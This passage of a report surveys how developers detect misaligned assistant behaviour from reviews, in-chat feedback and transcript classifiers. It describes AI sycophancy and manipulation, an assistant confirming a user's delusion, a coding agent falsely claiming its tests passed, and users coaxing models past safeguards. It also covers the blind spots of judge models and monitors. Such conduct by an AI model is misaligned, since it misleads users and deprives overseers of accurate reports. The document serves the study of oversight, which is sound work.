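Holzinger and Colletti trained models to predict an Amazon review's star rating from its text, using 300,000 reviews from 2014 to 2023. They trained each model on all the reviews up to a certain date and tested it on later ones. The models that fitted the training period best, which took account of word order, had an error of about 0.7 on reviews from that period. On later reviews, the error of some of these models rose by as much as 0.128, or nearly a fifth.

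A simpler model that ignored word order deteriorated less. But it started with a higher error, and its average error on later reviews was no lower than the more complex model's. A team should therefore compare classifiers by their accuracy on recent reviews, because a classifier whose accuracy barely changes may have been poor from the start.

*From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) reports a much faster decline in a classifier that predicted which questions on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, would attract a lot of engagement. Without retraining, its ROC-AUC fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45 in 52 weeks. ROC-AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen popular question above a randomly chosen unpopular one, so the classifier ended up worse than guessing, which would score 0.5. Forum users' interests probably change faster than the way people describe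 faults, so a complaint classifier might stay accurate for longer.

The WeChat feedback was much more stable. For each service, Jiang and colleagues compared the faults users reported in the first week after each of eight releases from a single year. They converted each text into 768 numbers and calculated how far one version's texts would have to move, on average, to match another's. The distances were close to those between two random halves of the same version's feedback, so the topics had barely changed.

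This is good evidence that common complaints stay much the same, but weak evidence about rare ones. Each version had about 10,000 pieces of feedback, so complaints about flattery could have doubled from 20 to 40 while more than 99% of the collection stayed the same. The researchers also selected the feedback about faults with a fixed classifier, which might have discarded an unfamiliar kind of complaint before the comparison began.

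### Definitions that change during labelling

People can change a definition without meaning to. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine professionals grade the output of a language model that extracted names from tweets. Five wanted to add a new criterion when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two, for example, at first rejected any answer that included something other than a proper noun, but later wanted to accept answers in which most items were proper nouns.

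The researchers call this "criteria drift". They doubt that more time would have ended it, because participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs they saw. The study was small and the sessions short, but the task was also much simpler than deciding whether a chatbot manipulated someone.

The same could easily happen when labelling complaints. An analyst might start by looking for complaints about praise, then reach a review that says "It backs down whenever I push." If she starts counting such reviews as sycophancy at number 400 and doesn't relabel the earlier ones, her first 399 labels follow a narrower definition than the rest. If the reviews are in date order, sycophancy will seem to have increased. Shuffling them first would prevent this false trend, though her labels would still be inconsistent.

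Written definitions would make such changes easier to spot, but research teams rarely publish them. *Software Change Request in AI-Synthesized Software Evolution* (Nadeem, Shahzad and Majeed, 2026) reviewed 25 studies of user feedback, nearly all on app reviews, and found only one that had created explicit guidelines for its labellers.

Sometimes a team has good reason to change its categories. OpenAI decided to add sycophancy to its release tests after the April 2025 update showed that the existing tests missed it. Leaving categories unchanged keeps the counts comparable, but the team may then be counting the wrong problems.

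### Searching for new words and topics

A team can keep up with users' vocabulary by adding similar words to its keyword list. The team starts with a word such as "sycophantic", converts it and thousands of candidate words into vectors, and adds the candidates whose vectors are closest. Team members then read a sample of the reviews that each new word finds and remove any word that finds mostly irrelevant reviews.

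The list can contain only terms that were candidates, and the 73 keywords that Noshin and colleagues drew from research papers did not include "yes man". Taking candidates from each month's reviews would help, but a language model trained before "glazing" meant flattery might place it closer in meaning to "icing" than to "praise". No keyword list is likely to catch a complaint like "I asked three times and it changed its mind three times", which contains only ordinary words.

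Topic discovery needs no list of words. The team runs a topic model each month and looks for new groups of feedback. This can find new slang once enough people use it, but complaints that are rare or worded in varied ways may never form a group. The groups also change from run to run, so the team can't directly compare May's counts with June's.

### Detecting emerging issues

Gao, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Online App Review Analysis for Identifying Emerging Issues*, built IDEA, a tool that bases the topics for each version of an app on a weighted mix of the same topics in earlier versions. It then measures how much each topic's words have changed since the last version and flags the topic as an emerging issue if the change is more than 1.25 standard deviations above the recent average. The researchers set this threshold for about 10% of topics to exceed it, so IDEA will probably flag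 something even after an uneventful release.

IDEA's precision and recall were both about 60% on six apps when the researchers checked its results against changelogs, the lists of changes that developers publish with each version. But a changelog covers only what developers know about and choose to mention. If IDEA had found a real problem that nobody at the company had recognised, it would have counted as a false alarm.

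Gao, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Emerging app issue identification from user feedback*, then tried IDEA on WeChat, which was receiving about 60,000 reviews a day. Its results changed each time they ran it on the same reviews, because the topic model starts from random values. They replaced it with DIVER, which looks for words, and combinations of words, that suddenly become more common. It flags a combination if:

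$$\frac{P_v(t) - \bar{P}(t)}{\sigma(t)} > 1.2$$

Here $P_v(t)$ is the share of feedback containing the combination $t$ days after the release of version $v$. $\bar{P}(t)$ and $\sigma(t)$ are the average and standard deviation of that share $t$ days after earlier releases. This comparison prevents false alarms about words such as "download", which become more common after every release. DIVER also compares each day with earlier days of the same version, and a combination has to pass both tests.

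DIVER helped WeChat's developers find 18 emerging issues in one month. Its precision was 0.665, compared with 0.372 for IDEA. Its recall was 100%, but the developers had used DIVER to help compile the list of real issues, so a problem that both DIVER and the developers missed would not have lowered that figure.

On 1 July 2017, ten users of a test version of WeChat complained about missing sound. Their complaints made up more than 30% of that version's feedback, enough for DIVER to have raised an alarm if it had been running. The developers didn't notice the fault until 7 July, two days after the full release. An AI company that tries an update on a small group first could also catch problems before full release, because even ten complaints would stand out.

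However, both tools discard useful evidence from complaints about an assistant's conduct because they remove emotional words as noise, including "beautiful" in IDEA and "amazing" in DIVER. "Beautiful" is one of the stock openings that Reddit users recognised as flattery, and the complaint "It calls everything I write amazing" would lose its most informative word. *Emerging App Issue Identification via Online Joint Sentiment-Topic Tracing* (Gao, Zeng and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool that tracks the topics users discuss negatively and improves on IDEA's F1 score by 22.3%. That tool would miss an increase in users who were delighted to be flattered.

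Slow changes are also hard to detect. Suppose the share of reviews that call an assistant too agreeable rises by 0.1 percentage points with each version, and normally varies with a standard deviation of about 0.5 points. Each new version's share is then only about 0.2 points, or 0.4 standard deviations, above the average of the previous three. That is well below DIVER's threshold, but after 20 versions the share has risen by two points. A behaviour that has been present since launch may never look like an emerging issue.

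Some serious problems produce too few complaints to stand out. Jiang and colleagues examined 509 known issues that users had reported, each rated on a five-level severity scale. More serious issues generally drew more feedback, but one at the second-highest level drew only 15 reports, while one at the lowest level drew 10,500.

### Relabelling a reference sample

A team can check whether its own definition has changed by setting aside perhaps 1,000 old reviews, including many that the classifier did not flag, and relabelling them every few months. The team should hide the old labels from the labellers and mix the old reviews with new ones. Otherwise labellers may repeat a label just to be consistent, as one participant in Shankar and colleagues' study did twice.

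Suppose labellers mark 100 reviews in the reference sample as complaints about sycophancy in January and 130 in July. The reviews are the same, so the labellers are applying the category about 30% more broadly. If complaints in equally large samples of new reviews also rose from 200 to 260, the broader definition could explain the whole increase. The team could check by relabelling July's new reviews using January's written definition. It should also run the classifier on the reference sample after every update to see whether the update alone changes the number of flags.

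An old sample can't include slang that users adopted later or complaints about behaviour the model hadn't yet shown, so the team also needs to label a fresh random sample each time.

If the mix of reviewers differs, the team should also compare programmers with programmers and students with students. It can leave out clues that depend on how an app collects feedback, such as star ratings. Devine and colleagues found that adding ratings and similar data to the text significantly improved the detection of bug reports in only one of seven datasets, so leaving them out may have little effect on detection.

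### Users' phrases and safety categories

None of these methods, including relabelling, can find conduct that users don't describe, and users may not have a word for what is happening to them. Someone who gradually lets an assistant make all his decisions might write only "I ask it before I text anyone", which a classifier would probably label as praise for a useful app.

Users sometimes describe a model's behaviour with words borrowed from other contexts. In the Reddit discussions that Noshin and colleagues studied, some users compared their dependence on ChatGPT's approval to addiction, and one warned that its praise would give students "main-character-syndrome". An analyst would understand these comments, but a search for "sycophancy" or "manipulation" could miss them.

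Even a familiar phrase can describe several behaviours:

| What a user might write | Possible misalignment | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| "It's a yes man" | Sycophancy | The user asked for encouragement |
| "It keeps contradicting itself" | Sycophancy, if its answers follow the user's wording | Capability error |
| "It makes me feel bad for leaving" | Manipulation | A scripted message in the app |
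| "It just lectures me" | Overrefusal | A justified refusal |
| "It lied to me" | Deception | Hallucination |
| "Nobody else understands me like this" | Sycophancy, or manipulation through false intimacy | Helpful support |

One Reddit user complained that ChatGPT contradicted itself about medicine, cars and current events, and suspected that it was trying to agree with whoever was asking. Without that remark, an analyst would probably have classified the complaint as an accuracy problem.

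Categories built from complaints can't fully match categories built from safety concerns. Complaints describe what a user experienced, while a category such as deception also depends on why the model acted as it did, which the user usually can't know. The match is closest for overrefusal, which users can see.

A team can give each complaint two labels, one for what the user wrote and one for what happened, which stays blank until someone has checked the conversation. If the team checked 200 complaints that said "It lied to me" and found four cases of deception, it could estimate that about 2% of complaints with that phrase involve deception. It would need to repeat the check after major updates, since a new model might hallucinate less and deceive more. The team should also keep categories that have no complaints, because users wouldn't report covert influence they hadn't noticed.

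## Mining the conversations themselves

A developer already has users' conversations with the assistant, so it doesn't have to wait for complaints. Many of these conversations contain feedback, such as "no, I said Tuesday" or "thanks, that worked", from users who weren't trying to report anything. The developer can also have a language model judge the assistant's replies directly, even in conversations where the user seemed happy.

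### How often users react in the chat

Users give feedback in their chat messages much more often than through thumbs ratings. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied a coding assistant that Google uses internally. Over nine weeks, the 372 programmers in the sample sent about 36,000 messages but rated only about 200 replies, or 0.6%. A language model found positive or negative feeling in about 8% of the messages, nearly all of it negative.

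People checked a sample of the model's labels and found that 75% were right. The model had tended to mislabel pasted error messages as anger, so the researchers used a second prompt to separate those messages from the programmer's own words. Nam and colleagues also point out that a user may be satisfied with a plausible but subtly wrong answer.

Tone is only one sign of what a user thinks of a reply. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, sorted feedback into five categories, which might look like this if an assistant had given the wrong year for a treaty:

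| Category | What the user might write next |
|---|---|
| Positive feedback | "Perfect, thanks" |
| Rephrasing the request | "I'm asking when they signed it, not when talks began" |
| Pointing out an error and correcting it | "No, it was 1648" |
| Pointing out an error without correcting it | "That's wrong" |
| Asking for something that was missing | "Which treaty do you mean?" |

The researchers labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations from two public collections. One, LMSYS-Chat-1M, comes from a site where people compare models. The other, WildChat, comes from a free chatbot whose users agreed to share their conversations. Two of the researchers agreed fairly well on which messages contained feedback, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.70. From the fifth message on, 109 of 111 messages counted as feedback. The definition is broad, since it includes any request for a missing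 detail.

GPT-4o mini, an older and fairly weak model, then detected the feedback with 61% precision and 36% recall. Flagging messages at random would have had about the same precision, because more than 60% of the labelled messages contained feedback. On an easier test the model had 100% precision, but every message in that test contained feedback, so false positives were impossible. Newer models would probably do much better.

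### What the reactions point to

Liu and colleagues found no sign that refusals cause a lot of negative in-chat feedback, even though people often complain about refusals in app reviews. From each collection, they sampled 1,000 replies that had led to negative feedback, 1,000 that had led to positive feedback and 1,000 at random. Refusals made up less than 3% of every group, and the share hardly differed between groups from the same collection. A developer who searched these conversations for unhappy users would have found refusals about as often as by reading at random.

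This may be partly because some people leave after being refused, so there is no next message to classify. Most of the models also date from 2023, and the result might differ for an assistant that refuses more often.

Praise was a poor sign of good behaviour. An automated scoring tool rated user messages that led to praise as slightly more toxic than random messages. When the researchers read examples, they found users praising models for answering improper requests. Some users in the LMSYS collection were trying to get around a model's safeguards and used praise to encourage it to go further. A system that treated every "great job" as a success would count these safety failures as good replies, and training on that praise could reinforce them, much as thumbs ratings reinforced flattery in GPT-4o.

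### What users know that a model judge misses

Some evidence suggests that developers would often be wrong to dismiss a user's objection to a reply as noise just because a language model, asked to judge the reply, approves of it.

Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rewrite replies that users had objected to, once with the objection and once without it. They then compared the two rewrites using a reward model, which scores replies. On the LMSYS conversations, the rewrite based on the user's objection scored higher only 19% of the time when the reward model was given just the original request, and 48% when it was also given the objection. So the feedback seemed to add little.

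In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that the problem lies in the scoring. They took 500 answers to difficult questions and damaged each in four ways, such as reversing a cause and its effect. In one example, a database command that should delete inactive users loses its condition and deletes all users. Gemini 3 Flash then tried to improve each damaged answer, with and without a short remark about the error like one a user might make.

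The researchers also used 1,000 real cases in which a user objected to a reply. They left out objections that reflected only one person's needs, such as wanting a pasta recipe to be vegan. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether each rewrite fixed the problem. It also compared pairs of rewrites without access to the user's feedback.

| Result | Damaged answers | Real cases |
|---|---|---|
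| Fixed without feedback | 86.3% | 70% |
| Fixed with feedback | 95.6% | 89% |
| Cases fixed only with feedback | 205 | 215 |
| Judge preferred the fixed answer in those cases | 54.6% | 34.0% |

The most important result is in the last row, where the judge preferred the unfixed answer 63% of the time in the real cases that only the feedback had fixed.

When an original answer and its damaged copy differed only in these errors, the judge chose the original at least 96% of the time. Rewrites, however, differ in many ways at once, and those made without feedback contained more changes of style and fewer of substance. Don-Yehiya and colleagues think the judge was rewarding polish.

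They also found that a model is worse at judging problems it can't solve without help. Gemini 3 Flash judged pairs of rewrites by a smaller model, in which only one rewrite fixed the error. It chose the correct one 88% of the time on problems it could fix without help, and 72% of the time on those it could fix only with feedback.

The figures for real cases are much less certain than those for damaged answers. Human checkers and Gemini agreed well on whether the rewrites had fixed the problem in the damaged answers (kappa 0.81), but much less on the real cases (kappa 0.24, from 63 usable examples). Some of the 215 answers may therefore not have been fixed, and the judge may sometimes have been right to prefer the other one. But even on the damaged answers, where the error was known, the judge preferred the fixed version only slightly more than half the time.

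These were mostly errors of fact and logic, not cases of manipulation or flattery. Still, a company that uses a model to check complaints should let it see what the user objected to. A sycophantic model might then side with any user who objects. The company could test for this by attaching invented objections to sound replies and counting how many the model accepts.

### Dissatisfaction that users don't state

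Users who dislike a reply do not always object to it. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) used 107 English conversations with ChatGPT in which the users themselves had marked the replies that dissatisfied them. It tested whether a classifier could pick out the user messages that followed those replies, which made up about 17.8% of the 824 user messages.

They scored each classifier by the area under its precision–recall curve, which is roughly its average precision as it flags more messages. Random guessing would score 17.8%. The best methods scored about 33%, so they did better than chance, but most of their flags were wrong.

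GPT-5.1 scored about 20% when given only the assistant's reply, barely better than guessing, and about 26% when given only the user's next message. The test was small, but it supports the idea that a user's reaction contains information that a model can't get from the reply alone.

A user's reaction can be very brief. One dissatisfied user asked for an Instagram bio for a watch shop and then wrote just "SHORTER". Another user asked for "10 more" ideas and then "5 more", which looks more like satisfaction. Comparing each message with the same user's previous one helped some methods a lot, raising the score of one from 20% to 33%. The benefit largely disappeared in Polish, Spanish and Japanese, but Saito and colleagues had only 6 to 26 conversations in each of those languages.

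Even a perfect detector of dissatisfaction would miss misalignment that users enjoy or don't notice. Finding it requires examining what the assistant did.

### Classifying 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues did this on a large scale with Claude conversations. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could undermine a user's own judgment by distorting their beliefs about reality, replacing their moral judgments with the assistant's, or leading them to hand over personal decisions. The researchers say "potential" because a transcript rarely shows what someone truly values or does afterwards.

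Suppose a man tells Claude that the lights at his office flicker whenever he sits down, and that his colleagues must be watching him. Claude answers that the flickering confirms his suspicion. He thanks Claude and describes more evidence.

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first screens the conversations and discards those with little relevance, such as purely technical help, and those in which the user has harmful aims. This screening reduced 1,499,397 consumer conversations from one week in December 2025 to 110,233, or about 7%.

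Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, then rates the conversation from "none" to "severe" for each of the three kinds of potential. The instructions treat confident agreement with a delusion as severe, particularly if it continues and the user rarely questions it. They exclude role-play the user knows is fictional. Opus also rates four conditions that might make harm more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment, dependence, and vulnerability such as a personal crisis.

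If the potential is moderate or severe, Opus looks for signs that it had an effect, such as the man writing that he has confronted a colleague. Opus then writes a short description of what he and Claude did. A program groups similar descriptions from many conversations, and a model summarises each group, using illustrative phrases instead of exact quotations. The researchers read these summaries rather than the man's conversation.

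Roughly 1,100 conversations in that week's sample, or 0.076%, had severe potential to distort reality. According to Anthropic, about 1 in 2,100 conversations had severe potential to distort value judgments, and about 1 in 6,000 had severe potential to distort actions. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

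The summaries suggest why so few of these users would complain. Sycophantic agreement was the most common way Claude might have distorted someone's view of reality, and outright fabrication was much rarer. Most users wanted confirmation and built on it when they got it. In another group of conversations, Claude wrote complete romantic messages for users, sometimes with instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them. Users responded with remarks like "perfect", which a classifier of in-chat feedback would count as praise.

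Opus found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Sharma and colleagues consider these figures minimums, since people who regret following advice may never come back to say so.

### How accurate the ratings are

To check Opus, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales, and Opus gave exactly the same rating in 74% of the 350 comparisons. The researchers deliberately included many severe cases, so the test measures fairly well whether Opus recognises severity, but not how often it would rate an ordinary conversation as severe. If that happened once in 1,300 conversations, false alarms alone could account for the whole 0.076%, and 50 conversations are far too few to rule this out.

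The screening step's recall of almost 90% has a different weakness. The researchers measured it against Opus's ratings rather than a person's, so any problem that both models missed would not have lowered it.

The results contained some mistakes. For example, the classifier for users who treat the AI as their master also flagged users who made the AI call *them* master. Sharma and colleagues say their method gives a broad picture, not precise estimates.

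People can also reasonably disagree with the definition. In a separate experiment with invented conversations, a user with a 5 pm deadline hadn't eaten by early afternoon and asked the assistant to just decide what to do. Two replies advised stopping to eat. The one that gave direct orders counted as disempowering, while the one that added that the user knew their own situation best did not. Many people would want the direct reply, and it's hard to see how it would harm them.

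That experiment tested whether using a preference model to score replies during training would discourage disempowering ones. The model had been trained to give high scores to helpful, honest and harmless replies. The researchers generated 32 replies to each of 360 prompts and had the model score them. Selecting the highest-scoring replies hardly changed the share that were disempowering, so training with the model would probably neither solve the problem nor make it much worse.

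This measure partly overlaps with misalignment. Claude is being sycophantic when it confirms a delusion, but when it drafts a break-up message on request, it may be doing what both its developer and the user want. Only the user can say whether the message expressed how they felt.

### What users thought of these conversations

Sharma and colleagues applied the same classifiers to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Users gave about 80% of them a thumbs-up. The researchers compared this baseline with the ratings of conversations that Opus had flagged.

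| What Opus found in the conversation | Thumbs-up rate |
|---|---|
| Potential to distort beliefs about reality | Above baseline |
| Potential to distort value judgments | Above baseline |
| Potential to distort actions | Above baseline |
| Signs that the user had adopted false beliefs | Above baseline |
| Signs that the user had adopted the assistant's judgments | Below baseline |
| Signs that the user had acted on its advice, often with regret | Below baseline |

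A team that read only the conversations with a thumbs-down would therefore miss roughly four in five or more of the potentially disempowering ones. Reading a random sample of rated conversations would work better.

The low ratings in the last two rows are partly a matter of definition, because regret was one of the signs Opus looked for. The row about adopted judgments is also doubtful. The researchers say elsewhere in the paper that they found no such examples when they developed the classifier on rated conversations, and they don't explain where the examples behind the rating came from.

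The result for false beliefs is more informative. Someone who falsely believes that Claude helped them uncover a conspiracy has good reason to be grateful. These users were still pleased even when they appeared to have acted on their beliefs.

The comparison has limits. Each rating covers a whole conversation, so a user might approve of 30 useful answers and overlook one bad one. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more balanced reply. Raters are also self-selected. But the pattern was similar across topics, so it is less likely to be explained by people giving higher ratings to conversations about their personal lives.

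### The rise during 2025

In the same rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential grew over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The new models may have contributed, but they are probably not the only cause, because the increase continued over several months and a change in the model alone would probably have caused a sudden jump.

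Better models could raise the share of rated conversations that are potentially disempowering without behaving any worse. Suppose users rate 100,000 conversations in a month, of which 2,000 are potentially disempowering and 30,000 concern code that didn't work. A new model writes better code, and the number of ratings about broken code falls to 10,000. The number of potentially disempowering conversations stays at 2,000, but their share rises from 2% to 2.5% because there are now only 80,000 ratings.

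The topics that people rated did change in roughly this way, with software development making up a shrinking share and riskier topics such as mental health and relationships a growing one. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the rates also rose within the riskier topics. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or more people in difficult circumstances may have started rating conversations. Anthropic also reports that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next. If correct, this makes it harder to attribute the rise to the models alone.

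Comparing the old and new models' next replies to the same partial conversations would be much better evidence than the trend in ratings, but it wouldn't capture how a new model changes what people say to it later.

### Complaints compared with transcripts

Transcripts cover far more users than complaints do, including satisfied users and those who never report anything. But a classifier can find only what its definition includes. Sharma and colleagues' definition of reality distortion excludes failed tasks such as incorrect code, and their screening removes most technical conversations. If a coding agent falsely reported that its tests had passed, their method would probably not count it, though the programmer might well complain.

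Transcripts also end with the conversation, so they don't show what happened afterward, such as whether a user's sister ever spoke to him again. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow a belief that grew over several weeks, whereas a parent's complaint can describe months of change. Anthropic says its safeguards mainly check individual exchanges and may also miss patterns that develop over time.

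Complaints are better for privacy, since the writer decides what to disclose. Scanning every conversation means processing people's accounts of illnesses, affairs and suicidal thoughts, most of which they never meant as feedback. Sharma and colleagues reduced the intrusion by having only software read the individual conversations in the main sample, but this meant nobody could open a flagged conversation to check whether Opus was right. The researchers noticed during development that summaries of grouped conversations were sometimes inaccurate.

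Rated conversations offer a partial way around this because researchers can read them. They can check a classifier on rated conversations, then run it on the rest without reading them. But the two sets differ, so a classifier that works well on rated conversations may raise more false alarms on ordinary ones. Haiku's screening kept about 22% of a sample of rated conversations, compared with 7% of ordinary ones.

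Outsiders have much less access to transcripts than to complaints. Only Anthropic can run a study like this one on Claude. Sharma and colleagues published their prompts so that other companies could repeat the analysis, but an independent researcher would need the conversations to check the results. Liu and colleagues had to use public collections in which most of the models were already old, and they say the lack of recent data holds back this kind of research. Public collections also come from people who were testing models or had agreed to share their chats, and who are probably less likely to confide in a chatbot about a delusion or a failing marriage.

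Complaints are better at revealing problems that nobody had thought to look for, as long as users can see them, because a transcript classifier first needs a definition of the problem. Sharma and colleagues developed theirs partly by asking a model to summarise anything in rated conversations that affected users' empowerment, then grouping the summaries. This method can reveal patterns that no user has complained about. But the researchers had already told the model what kind of thing to look for, and the model may leave out behaviour that it classes as normal.

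A developer can use complaints to define a behaviour and transcripts to count how often it occurs. Suppose a few users complain that an assistant keeps telling them their friends are the problem. The developer writes a definition of this behaviour and runs a classifier on 200,000 conversations that users have agreed to share. People check the flagged conversations and confirm 400 cases. The user objected during the chat in only 8 of them, or 1 in 50. If objections fell in the next version, repeating the count would show whether the behaviour had become less common too.
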